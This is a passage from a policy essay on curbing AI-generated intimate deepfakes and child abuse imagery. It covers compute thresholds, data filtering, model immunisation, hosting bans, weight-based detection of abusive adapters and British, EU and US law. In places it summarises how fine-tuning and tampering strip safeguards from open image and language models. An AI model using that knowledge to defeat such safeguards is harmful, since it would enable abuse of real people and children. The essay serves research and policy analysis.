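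Kaplan's data also illustrate why models trained with similar compute can differ in ability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before later training. But they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Reinforcement learning can produce gains like these without a larger pretraining run.

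The case for lowering the 10²⁶ threshold is strong for frontier risks, because legislators meant it to single out the most advanced models and by late 2026 it missed some of them. The EU's threshold still appears to serve that purpose better. But lowering 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would not catch a LoRA, whose training compute would still be hundreds of millions of times too small.

### Could a threshold be low enough to catch abuse?

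A threshold low enough to catch a 15-minute LoRA would also catch an enormous amount of ordinary computing. Puri tested a version of the proposal to lower thresholds by estimating the compute for five everyday uses of AI. His estimates, converted to FLOP, are below.

| Ordinary use | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Transcribing eight hours of calls at a 20-person call centre | 10¹³–10¹⁴ |
| Screening a 1,000-person organisation's email for phishing for eight hours | 10¹⁴–10¹⁵ |
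| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10¹⁶–10¹⁷ |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 10¹⁷–10¹⁸ |
| Training an advertising recommendation system once | 10¹⁸–10¹⁹ |

Puri concludes that each of these uses needs more compute than any of his simulated attacks. That seems too strong for the two smallest. His fake-account campaign involves at least 50,000 posts of at least 50 tokens each, written by a model with at least 2 billion parameters. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so even the smallest version needs roughly

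50,000 × 50 × 2 × 2,000,000,000 = 10¹⁶ FLOP.

That is at least ten times his estimate for email screening and a hundred times his estimate for the call centre.

However, his policy conclusion requires only the weaker claim that the ranges overlap. The largest version of the same campaign, with 100,000 posts of 100 tokens each from a 30-billion-parameter model, needs about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is within his range for the protein predictions. A regulator who saw only the number of operations therefore couldn't tell the propaganda campaign from the protein predictions.

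Most of Puri's figures also measure the compute used to run a model, while the legal thresholds count the compute used to train it, so his figures are more relevant to export controls or limits on access to chips. The exception is the recommendation system, for which he estimated training compute. That estimate is 37 to 370 times the compute used to train the LoRA, so any training threshold that caught the LoRA would also catch the recommendation system.

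A lower threshold would be even harder to enforce. Large training runs need data centres, which regulators could monitor, but people can train a LoRA at home on a gaming graphics card. A law based on self-reported compute totals would depend on offenders reporting themselves. People could also stay under the threshold by training for slightly less time, or by starting from an adapter that someone else had partly trained.

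A more sensible aim is to catch the base models, which come from a few companies and supply most of what a fine-tune can do. The threshold would have to be about 10²² FLOP to be sure of including Stable Diffusion. It would also include hundreds of other models, since Epoch AI had found at least 201 above ten times that threshold in mid-2025. If all their developers had to carry out the EU's full systemic-risk duties, regulators would receive many assessments of models with no plausible connection to image abuse or catastrophe.

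The EU's figure of 10²³ shows that a low threshold is workable if the duties are light. But the duties matter more here than the number. They mostly concern documentation and copyright, so lowering the figure slightly to include Stable Diffusion wouldn't require its developer to prevent abuse.

### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

Instead of using compute, lawmakers could decide which models to regulate by their capabilities, developer, outputs or intended use. The table compares these triggers for three kinds of model.

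| Trigger | Frontier language model | Open image or video base model | LoRA of a real person |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability | Caught | Usually missed | Missed |
| A specific harmful ability | Caught if it has the ability | Caught if someone tests for it | Caught if someone tests it with its base |
| Company size | Usually caught | Depends on the company | Missed |
| Modality (text, image, video) | Depends on the rule | Caught | Missed, unless the rule covers small adaptations |
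| Intended use | Usually missed | Usually missed | Caught if someone can prove the purpose |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a trigger based on general capability, which would cover general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. This would include efficient models that fall below 10²⁶ FLOP, but like the Frontier Model Forum's definitions, it would drop models as better ones appeared. That makes it a poor fit for image abuse, even if the tests included pictures, because offenders still use Stable Diffusion 1.5.

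A regulator could more directly test for a specific harmful ability, such as whether an image model of any size will readily produce a realistic nude picture of an identifiable adult. Puri warns that such tests require expert staff and go out of date, and that dishonest developers could train a model to do badly on them. Regulators could feasibly test a few dozen base models, but not tens of thousands of community files.

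The US government has restricted particular models without waiting for a compute rule. In June 2026 it effectively limited the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. ARI, an American advocacy group, describes these actions as a de facto licensing scheme. Such interventions can respond quickly to new abilities, but they are harder for developers to predict than a compute threshold.

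Company size works best when combined with another criterion, such as compute. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for models above 10²⁵ FLOP whose developers earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The financial conditions protect universities and startups. A rule based on size alone would cover xAI and perhaps Alibaba, whose Wan models lead in explicit video, but it could miss the smaller companies that made Stable Diffusion and Flux.

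Rules to prevent image abuse would work better if they selected models by modality rather than by compute. A law could give every developer of a capable image or video generator a few specific duties, with a low compute threshold only to exclude student and toy projects. Biden's order took a similar approach to biological models. The AI Act's guidelines already mention text-to-image and text-to-video models, and the Commission may consider modality when deciding whether a smaller model poses a systemic risk. But the Commission would still have to show that the model's abilities or impact were comparable to those of the most advanced models, which would be difficult for an ageing image generator.

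The drawback of a modality rule is that it would also cover tools for illustrators, architects and film-makers. The burden would depend on the duties the rule imposed. A requirement to keep sexual images of children out of training data is easier to justify for every image developer than a requirement to hire outside auditors.

Of these triggers, only intended use naturally covers people who make LoRAs. It needs no compute threshold and doesn't affect a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on cows. Criminal offences for abuse generators are based on intended use, and Anderljung and colleagues expected the law to deal with dangerous narrow models in the same way.

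But purpose is often hard to prove from a file, since the same LoRA of an actress can make a film poster or a sexual deepfake. A base model has even more uses, so its developer could truthfully say it was made for art. A rule about intended use therefore can't replace duties for companies that release base models.

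## Where between the base model and the finished image do safeguards work?

Duties on companies that release base models will help only if they can build safeguards that still work once users have the model. Other companies and people also handle a model before it produces an abusive image, and some of them can intervene where the developer can't.

Kamachee and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a model passes from its developer through a hosting platform to the many people who modify it, build it into apps or run it at home. They concentrate on developers and platforms because a small number of them supply everyone else.

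A safeguard's position in this chain affects whom it can stop. A filter in a nudify app could stop a teenager who knows no other tool, but someone who runs a model at home would never encounter it. Safeguards inside the base model apply to both users, provided nobody removes the safeguards.

### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months later. Both could turn a sentence into a nearly photographic picture. OpenAI filtered sexual images out of DALL-E 2's training data and kept the model on its own servers. It also blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, checked the finished pictures, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers still got some sexual images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make non-consensual intimate images at scale.

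Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion on pictures from LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of captioned web images that included a good deal of pornography, and then published the model's weights. In December 2023 the researcher David Thiel reported that LAION-5B also contained child sexual abuse material. The dataset's creators released a cleaned version in August 2024, two years after Stable Diffusion came out. Stable Diffusion had a licence and a filter for sexual images, but nobody could enforce the licence on home users, and they could switch the filter off.

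Kamachee and colleagues see the choices made by OpenAI and Stability AI as a major reason for the difference in misuse. That is plausible, but these two cases can't show which choice mattered, because OpenAI both filtered its data and kept control of its model, while Stability AI did neither effectively. The difference is also hard to measure, because misuse of a hosted model leaves fewer public traces. Hosting alone can't be enough to prevent misuse, since xAI hosted Grok and it was still misused.

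Stability AI's later models make a better comparison, because the company released all their weights. It filtered adult images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, and seems to have included them again for SDXL, released in July 2023. Kamachee and colleagues counted what Civitai's users had made with each.

| Model | Adult images in the training data? | Results of three explicit image searches | Explicit fine-tunes | Explicit fine-tunes per 100 others |
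|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | Yes | Over 179,000 | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | Filtered | 128 | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Apparently yes | At least 300,000 | 19,015 | 69 |

The number of explicit fine-tunes fell about 200-fold from the first generation to the second, but this overstates the filter's effect because Stable Diffusion 2 was unpopular for nearly everything. The ratios in the last column imply that the number of other fine-tunes also fell, from roughly 76,000 to 930, or about 80-fold. Relative to other fine-tunes, explicit ones fell by about three-fifths.

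The filter may also have caused part of the wider collapse. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned the model because it couldn't make explicit images, though another complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists. The filter probably made Stable Diffusion 2 much less useful for abuse, but it may have prevented little abuse overall because anyone who disliked the new model could keep using the first version.

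### Leaving things out of the training data

Removing known abuse images from a training set is necessary but not enough, because a model may still be able to produce such images by combining what it learned from separate pictures of children and of adult pornography.

Kale and colleagues demonstrated this kind of combination with harmless features. They trained small image models on photographs of blonde people without glasses and of people with other hair colours who wore glasses. The models could then generate pictures of blonde people in glasses, though the training data included no such pictures. Increasing the number of training pictures of people in glasses from 750 to 1,000 raised the share of output showing both features from about 0.1% to 1.5%.

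A model's default output is a poor guide to what a determined user can get from it. The sharp rise described above suggests that a developer could prevent a combination by removing most examples of one ingredient. But when Kale and colleagues repeated the experiment with black hair and steered the model towards the combination, 250 pictures of glasses were enough for more than a quarter of the output to show both. With only 64 pictures, about a tenth of the output did.

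A developer who wants to rule out AI CSAM has to remove either children or sexual content from the training data. Child-safety organisations recommend removing children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content, and companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have promised to follow their guidance. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 automatic ways to find children in captioned images. The best method found 94% of the images that showed children, but it also wrongly flagged 35% of those that didn't. If 7% of a two-billion-image dataset showed children, that method would miss about 8.5 million images of them.

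Creţu and colleagues then trained image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of two datasets. They tried to generate a child wearing glasses, with the glasses standing in for sexual content, and asked people to judge the results. If a proportion r of pictures succeeds, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With ordinary prompts, the filtered models needed 12 attempts on one dataset and nine on the other to reach a 95% chance of success. By the formula, between a fifth and a third of the pictures succeeded. The filter did make the children in these pictures look older, about 15 on average compared with seven or eight without it. But the models were trained on far fewer pictures than a commercial model would be, and Creţu and colleagues expect a filter to work less well on a larger dataset.

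A short fine-tuning run undid most of the filter's effect. Afterwards, the filtered models needed at most one more attempt than the unfiltered ones. To test whether a perfect filter would do better, Creţu and colleagues used a Pokémon character that didn't exist when Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1.4. No prompt they tried produced it. After they fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses.

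They conclude that filtering gives hosted models limited protection and open-weight models none. That is fair if the person misusing the model knows how to fine-tune it. Kamachee and colleagues consider a wider group of users and argue that a filter still helps, because someone has to restore the missing ability before anyone can misuse the model. But one person can do this and share the file with thousands of others, which weakens their argument. A filtered model therefore offers much more protection if hosting sites refuse to distribute fine-tunes that undo the filter.

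Filtering also has drawbacks. Removing pictures that seemed to contain children cut each dataset by about 27%, and one of the filtered models became worse at drawing playgrounds. Removing these pictures also doesn't protect adult victims. To make NCII harder to produce, a developer would have to remove sexual content, which is harder to define than the presence of a child.

Few developers explain what they filter. Alibaba's technical report on Wan has one sentence about screening out inappropriate content, yet Wan became the leading model family for explicit video. The filter may have been weak, or users may have undone its effect. Alibaba did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for details. Only one of the ten video model developers they contacted answered, and its answer was brief. Kale and colleagues looked for public safety documents for 14 popular image and video generators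 and found none for five of them, including Midjourney and xAI's Grok Imagine. Only the documents for OpenAI's two Sora models discussed tests related to child sexual abuse material. The other developers may have safeguards they don't describe, but outsiders can't assess them.

### Can a model resist harmful fine-tuning?

Developers can also alter a finished model before they release it. In "unlearning", they train it further to suppress something it has learned. In "immunisation", they try to make later fine-tuning towards a chosen subject fail, while leaving the model easy to adapt for other purposes. They simulate an attacker fine-tuning the model, then adjust the weights until the simulated attack no longer works.

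Real attackers can fine-tune a model differently from the simulated one. Li, Wang and colleagues tested four immunisation methods on image generators and image classifiers in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (November 2026). For the generators, the forbidden ability was imitating a particular artist, such as Van Gogh. The protection often held when the fine-tuning matched the developer's expectations, but weakened substantially when it differed in fairly simple ways. In some cases, the immunised model learned the forbidden ability at least as quickly as an untreated one.

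Researchers have found much the same with language models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind, after which it scored above 0.74 on a scale of harmful compliance from 0 to 1 and kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general ability.

Developers of a defence tend to report better results than outsiders do. Hossain and colleagues cite a review of defences for open-weight models in which developers often claimed that their defences resisted thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights), but independent testers found that the best lasted only several hundred. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluation without Generation* that the median harmless adapter in a sample from Civitai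 had been trained for about 1,600 steps. Steps on a language model and an image model aren't equivalent, but a defence that fails after a few hundred steps would probably not withstand ordinary fine-tuning by a hobbyist.

Kamachee and colleagues report that one newer method for image models resists up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual images. This would be a useful obstacle if independent tests confirmed it, but the results of Li and colleagues give reason to wait for those tests.

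AI CSAM presents two further difficulties. Many of these defences require training on examples of what the model must not learn, which developers generally can't lawfully do with abuse material. Kale and colleagues also found very little research on blocking a combination of two subjects while leaving each available separately. For example, an illustrator may need to fine-tune a model on images of children, and someone else may lawfully fine-tune it on adult pornography.

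For now, safeguards inside an open-weight model mainly stop people who use it without modifying it. A developer can learn more about people who would modify it by offering the model as a hosted service and watching what users try to do with it before publishing the weights. None of the ten video developers that Kamachee and colleagues studied reported doing this.

### What changed after Civitai's ban?

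Hosting sites can make a fine-tune harder for other people to find, but they can't prevent someone from making one at home. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that depict real people. In an update to Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), the Oxford Internet Institute expected the ban to remove all of the nearly 35,000 models its researchers had counted.

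Some of the banned models soon reappeared on Hugging Face. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which maps the technologies and companies behind AI-made NCII, cites a finding by the news site 404 Media that users had saved and uploaded more than 5,000 of them. That is about one for every seven models Civitai was due to remove. Hugging Face's rules prohibited sexual content made without consent, but Kamachee and colleagues report that some of the models stayed up for nearly five months despite several requests to remove them.

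Regular users of deepfake forums seem to have had little trouble finding replacements. On the 4chan board that Cui and colleagues studied in early 2026, people shared links to 1,451 explicit models, and 98.7% of them were on a single public archive of files that other sites had removed. Cui and colleagues therefore urge hosts to screen models before publishing them. If the archive closed, nearly all of those links would stop working, though its users might copy the files again.

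*It Takes a Forum* (2026) adds weaker evidence of displacement. It reports a brief rise in the sharing of models and related tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, about two months after Civitai's ban. The paper says only that this suggests possible displacement, and the timing doesn't support a stronger claim.

Image-sharing sites provide a parallel. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) examines three sites after MrDeepFakes, a major deepfake pornography site, closed and the US introduced a law against publishing such images. Sharing held up on all three, and some activity appears to have moved there from elsewhere. But the closure and the law came too close together to separate their effects, and an increase on the remaining sites doesn't mean that everyone who used the closed one moved.

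The evidence on Civitai has the same gap. Nobody has counted the people who used to find these models by browsing a large, respectable-looking site and didn't look for an archive after the ban. Before the ban, the models had been downloaded almost 15 million times in total, far more than a few forums would be expected to account for. The ban could therefore have stopped many casual users even though it barely inconvenienced the regulars.

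Civitai's approach also requires continuous work. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for words that often appear in the names of abusive models and found more than 29,000 results. Some of the words are ordinary, so the total is not a count of abusive models, but a moderator would still have to sort through the results.

### Why can't hosts just test suspicious models?

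People usually test whether a model can do something harmful by asking it to, but with child sexual abuse material, that test can itself be a crime. Kale and colleagues set out what different groups may do, mainly under American law.

| Group | Possess the material | Use digital fingerprints of it | Train a system on it | Generate it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and hosts | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
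| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ban on generating the material applies whatever the tester's motive, so developers either test harmless stand-ins, such as the glasses in the experiments above, or avoid the subject. Police are allowed to run the real test, but they often lack the money or the technical staff. Kale and colleagues want governments to authorise vetted institutions to run it under secure conditions.

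There are good reasons for these restrictions. Testing would create more abuse imagery, some of which might resemble real victims, and somebody would have to look at it. But the restrictions also prevent anyone outside law enforcement from directly checking whether a safeguard works. Testing a stand-in shows how models combine ideas in general, but a model might combine some ideas more easily than others.

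Some hosts block uploads whose fingerprints match a list of known abuse models, but even a small change to a file changes its fingerprint, and the list doesn't cover new models. Compiling the list can also mean visiting dark-web sites devoted to child abuse.

### Spotting abusive adapters without making a picture

In 2026, two research groups published methods that avoid this problem. Both methods examine the adapter itself, so no one has to generate or view an abusive image.

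Suriyakumar and colleagues load an adapter into its base model and feed in random noise. They record the activity inside the network and stop before the network produces an image. Adapters trained on different kinds of images change this activity in different ways, and a simple classifier can learn to tell them apart.

The researchers tested the method on real adapters specialised for child sexual abuse material, which they accessed through authorised organisations: 18 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 34 for SDXL and 74 for Flux. For comparison, they used around 1,000 adapters from Civitai, some harmless and some trained on adult pornography. The method caught every abusive adapter. It wrongly flagged under 1% of the harmless ones for the two Stable Diffusion models and about 4% for Flux. It also flagged a few of the pornographic adapters, some of which may have been trained on abuse material.

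A perfect score on 18 files is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a method that missed 15% of abusive adapters would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of catching all 18. For the 74 Flux adapters, a method that missed about 4% would have the same chance of catching them all. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against taking their results to mean near-perfect detection in practice.

False alarms could be a bigger problem for a host. If 100 of every 100,000 uploaded adapters are abusive and the method catches them all, wrongly flagging 1% of the rest would produce 999 false alarms, and only about one flag in 11 would be correct. At a 4% false-alarm rate, about one in 41 would be correct. Moderators can't settle doubtful cases by generating images, so they would need other evidence, such as the uploader's history. The method could still reduce 100,000 files to a few thousand for moderators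 to review.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Britain's AI Security Institute that takes even less computation because it doesn't run the model. For each layer, it calculates the direction in which the adapter's correction, BA, pushes the output most strongly. Together, these directions form a fingerprint of what the adapter learned. Unlike a file's fingerprint, it hardly changes when someone superficially alters the weights.

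Africa and colleagues tested their method on harmless adapters, not abusive ones. They trained 300 adapters on computer-generated faces of adults, youths and children, and tried to tell the three groups apart. The method ranked a randomly chosen member of a group above a randomly chosen non-member 99.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters for unrelated subjects such as birds and textures. When they hid what an adapter had learned about age so that it appeared only in response to a secret word, the figure fell to 83% overall but was still 96% for children.

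A detector like this finds adapters that have learned to draw children, and most of those are innocent, such as one a parent might have made for a birthday card. It would have to work alongside a detector that recognises sexual content, and nobody has published a test of that combination on abusive files. Africa and colleagues also found two moderately effective ways to evade their method and withheld the details.

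Still, a host would learn more from either method than from an uploader's description, since uploaders can write whatever they like. Africa and colleagues collected 63,288 image adapters from a large hosting site and found detailed training records in only 21% of them.

Both methods examine one adapter at a time, so offenders could combine two that look acceptable separately but may produce abuse material together. Neither method solves NCII. An adapter of an actress contains her likeness whether or not she agreed to it, so analyzing the weights can't reveal consent. For adults, a host has to ask for proof of consent or, like Civitai, ban models of real people.

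### Apps, advertising and payments

Filters on prompts and finished images work best where a company runs the model, because users can't remove them. The restrictions xAI introduced in January 2026 show that filters can cut misuse sharply even when late and incomplete. But a filter has to recognise what it should block, and few companies can lawfully collect realistic examples of AI CSAM. Kale and colleagues note that no public benchmark exists for such filters, so companies can't easily prove that theirs work.

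Makers of nudify apps don't want to block the images they sell, but other businesses can make the apps harder to find or pay for. Kale and colleagues say app stores could remove many of these apps after a simple text search, but found that stores and search engines mostly don't. Such a search would still miss apps disguised as harmless photo editors.

Advertising matters because these services need a steady supply of new customers. Kamachee and colleagues cite the analysis company Graphika's finding that 34 providers of synthetic NCII had over 24 million visitors in September 2023. Spam links to such services on social platforms had risen by more than 2,000% since the start of that year. Meta has removed adverts for nudify apps and sued the developer of one of them. No one has published a measurement of how many users either step deterred.

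Payment companies have more visible influence, though not over free tools. Their pressure on Civitai preceded a ban that researchers and campaigners had been demanding, and the ban affected everyone who used the site. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* notes that a service can switch to cryptocurrency. Many casual customers won't follow, however.

The best measurements of this kind of friction come from online piracy. Kamachee and colleagues cite research finding that removing pirate links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although anyone determined could still find the files. They expect a similar effect on deepfakes, especially because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it, and there is no lawful way to get a fake nude of a classmate.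 Someone looking for one might give up more readily or search harder.

People can also try to protect their own photographs with tools that make tiny, invisible changes meant to disrupt AI editing. Kale and colleagues report that simple processing can defeat these tools, which also can't protect pictures already posted.

### Are the costs worth it?

Most of these safeguards also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Making NCII takes nearly the same abilities as making a sexual image of a consenting adult or of someone who doesn't exist. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that some of this other use is lawful and that some countries may protect it as free expression. Removing all sexual content from a base model's training data would burden those users to protect others. A developer who objects to that could instead remove images of children, which would make AI CSAM harder to produce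 but leave adults exposed to NCII.

Rules at the hosting stage can be more selective than limits built into the base model. A site can allow adult content while banning models of real people and screening for child abuse material. It will still remove some harmless adapters by mistake, and the artists who made them will have a legitimate complaint. They can appeal those removals, but they have no similar recourse when the base model lacks an ability.

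Researchers have their own reasons to keep weights open, since nearly all the experiments on image safeguards described here used models that researchers could download, train and take apart. Kamachee and colleagues want developers to curate data, test models after fine-tuning and release them in stages, but they don't propose banning open weights. They accept that staged release would be harder for a university laboratory than for a large company.

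The objection that it is too late is strong for still images, because Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Flux are already on many home computers and a safer successor can't remove them. Kamachee and colleagues reply that early choices shape a community's habits and that each extra obstacle puts some people off. This is reasonable, but only up to a point. Users could ignore Stable Diffusion 2, which was filtered, because they already had an unfiltered model that was good enough.

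Developers of video models have a better chance, because the technology is still improving quickly and users have good reason to adopt each new release. If the best open video model were trained on strictly filtered data and its closest unfiltered rival were clearly worse, people who wanted abusive videos would have to accept lower quality or wait for someone to fine-tune the better model. Hosts would then have time to look for that fine-tune before it spread. If one major developer released an equally good model without filtering its training data, most of this advantage would disappear.

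## What do laws aimed at abuse generators and services cover?

Companies have little reason to adopt costly safeguards if their rivals don't have to, and compute thresholds don't require them for image tools. Some newer laws are instead based on what a tool is for, what someone did with it or how a service responded, so they can apply to a 200-kilobyte adapter as easily as to a frontier model.

### Britain's offences for tools

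In England and Wales it was already illegal to possess or distribute AI CSAM, however it was made, according to YJLC, a legal centre that specialises in cases involving young people. The CPS, the public prosecution service, lists a separate offence for possessing non-photographic images such as cartoons. But it was legal to own a model fine-tuned to produce these images. Offenders were selling such models at a significant profit, according to a government factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

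The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April, makes it a crime to create, adapt, possess or supply a generator of child abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years. A generator can be a program, a service or "information in electronic form", which would include a LoRA. Ministers decide when the offence takes effect, and in late August 2026 the official text of Part 5 still marked it as not in force.

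A second offence, in section 99 of the Act, covers making, adapting or supplying tools for creating fake intimate images, including nudify apps. Possessing such a tool is not a crime. The offence has been in force since 29 June 2026 and carries up to three years in prison.

The two offences treat general-purpose tools differently. The government's factsheet says the child abuse offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. The Act contains no exemption for developers as such, but the offence requires that someone made or adapted the tool for creating abuse images, which a company releasing a general image model normally has not done.

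The test for nudify tools is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the tool was made or supplied for creating fake intimate images. Ministers explained this test to Parliament in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026). The test should make it harder for a company to call its product a photo editor while advertising it as a way to undress people.

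Prosecutors don't have to prove that the tool's users lacked consent, but the supplier has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent non-consensual use. A service for adults who want sexual images of themselves could therefore break the law if it never checks who is in the photograph.

A hosted general assistant with weak filters is a harder case. Its owner could argue that a reasonable person would consider the product an all-purpose image editor, in which case the question of reasonable steps would not arise. A prosecutor could reply that the company knew how people were using the editor and kept supplying it. The government has reassured developers about the other offence, but courts don't have to apply that reassurance to this one.

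The law also covers users. Since 6 February 2026, it has been a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026*. Someone who orders a sexual deepfake on a forum can therefore commit an offence without using an AI model themselves.

### What British hosts must do

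A site that stores a user's file commits neither tool offence if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes it after finding out. This protects hosts that unknowingly store an abusive adapter among thousands of ordinary ones, but gives them little reason to look for one. New methods can detect abusive adapters from their weights, but it's unclear when a flag from these methods would count as knowledge. Because most flags may be false alarms, one alone probably wouldn't, but a host that ignores many of them might struggle to claim ignorance.

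Other duties concern images. The Crime and Policing Act requires platforms to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026), a law firm's guide. A person who doesn't comply with a formal decision about such images by the regulator, Ofcom, can face criminal charges. But the 48-hour duty doesn't obviously help a woman who finds a LoRA of herself on a hosting site, because a LoRA is a file of numbers, not an intimate image.

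On 16 November 2026, the government laid stricter Ofcom codes before Parliament. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026) explains that pornography sites will have to compare uploads with a database of known abuse material, and that platforms should remove users who share such material and stop them from returning. The rules also cover AI-generated material and carry fines of up to 10% of global revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). Matching uploads against a database works well for images that circulate for years, but it can't recognise newly generated ones.

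Platforms must also report the child abuse content they detect to the National Crime Agency, as Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports* describes. This could eventually give Britain its own version of the CyberTipline, but like the original, it would miss people who work offline.

According to Osborne Clarke, the Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can't interact with one another through it, it doesn't search several websites or databases, and it doesn't generate pornography. Ministers can now extend the Act's duties to AI services to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Until they do, an image generator's duties will depend partly on whether it has a social feed.

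### Permission to test

The Crime and Policing Act can remove some of the legal obstacles to testing models for AI CSAM. The factsheet describes a "Technology Testing Defence" that lets a minister authorise suitable organisations to possess abuse-image generators for purposes such as finding out what the models can do.

This resembles what Kale and colleagues proposed, but its value will depend on whom ministers authorise and on what conditions. A child-protection charity could test an open model before hosting sites distribute it widely, but a small developer may have neither secure premises nor staff prepared to see the results. The power permits tests but does not require them, so a company can choose not to find out whether its model can make AI CSAM.

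### The EU's ban and its criminal law

The EU's ban on nudification tools, which took effect at the start of December 2026, is among the AI Act's prohibitions. These have no compute threshold, and the Act's open-source exemptions don't apply to them. Companies that break a prohibition risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban applies to those who put AI systems on the market or use them professionally. The AI Act doesn't regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so national criminal law has to cover people who make abuse images at home. The Act also distinguishes a model from a complete AI system. A nudify app is clearly a system, but an adapter that does nothing without its base model may not be one.

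EU directives set minimum standards for national criminal law, but courts can't convict anyone under a directive until their country has written it into its own law. The 2011 directive on child sexual abuse covers realistic images of children who don't exist. However, it lets member states exempt people who make such images and keep them for private use, but only if they used no real abuse material and there is no risk of the images spreading. The European Commission proposed revising the directive in February 2024, and in June 2025 the European Parliament voted for the revision to cover AI systems "designed or adapted primarily" for child sexual abuse.

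For adults, a 2024 directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the public sharing of sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. It doesn't require them to punish someone who makes such an image and shows it to nobody.

### American law and the private home

American federal law focuses on images and what people do with them. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including AI-made ones, or to threaten to publish them. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act doesn't ban the tools that make these images, or making an image that stays private. The STOP CSAM bill, which a Senate committee approved in June 2025, also mainly covers services rather than models. It would let victims sue online services that host child sexual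 abuse material or help to spread it.

The government can punish people for possessing images of a real child's abuse, even at home. It can punish people for making or distributing abuse images of invented children only if the images are obscene, which in law means sexual material that is patently offensive and has no serious value.

*United States v. Anderegg* tests this division for AI. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin, installed Stable Diffusion on his laptop and added components that extended the range of images it could generate. They say he made hundreds of abuse images and sent some to a minor on Instagram. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with transferring them to a minor. None of the four charges concerns the model or the components he added.

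On 25 August 2026, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin upheld the dismissal of the possession charge. The opinion, reproduced in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), rests on two Supreme Court decisions. In 1969, the Court held that people may possess obscene material in their own homes. In 2002, it rejected the government's main reasons for banning sexual images of children who don't exist, including the argument that abusers could use them to groom real children.

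The Supreme Court had also rejected the argument that realistic computer-made images make it harder for the authorities to identify images of real abuse. AI has since made such images far more convincing. The appeals judges said this gave them some concerns about where the old decisions draw the line, but they held that only the Supreme Court could change its precedents. The judge who wrote the opinion and one colleague separately asked the Supreme Court to update its guidance, according to *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally* by PACT, a group that campaigns against child exploitation.

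The ruling's protection is limited because the government conceded that the images didn't depict any actual child and couldn't be linked to one. Images that put a real child's face into a sexual scene raise different issues, since the Supreme Court has said they affect the interests of real children. The decision would therefore do little to protect the many fine-tunes that reproduce known victims or child actors.

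The other charges against Anderegg, including production, also remain. Someone in those three states may therefore have a right to keep an obscene image even though making it was a crime. Most ways of acquiring such images, including downloading them, are still illegal. In Counsel Stack's *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, a different federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to a conviction for receiving obscene anime images, because the First Amendment doesn't protect obscenity whether or not the child is real.

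PACT objects that the models behind AI abuse images learn from existing pictures. This argument is strongest for a LoRA trained on photographs of a real victim's abuse, which are already a crime to possess. *Anderegg* didn't involve the question of whether images made with such a LoRA count as depicting the victim if her face isn't recognisable.

### One adapter in three jurisdictions

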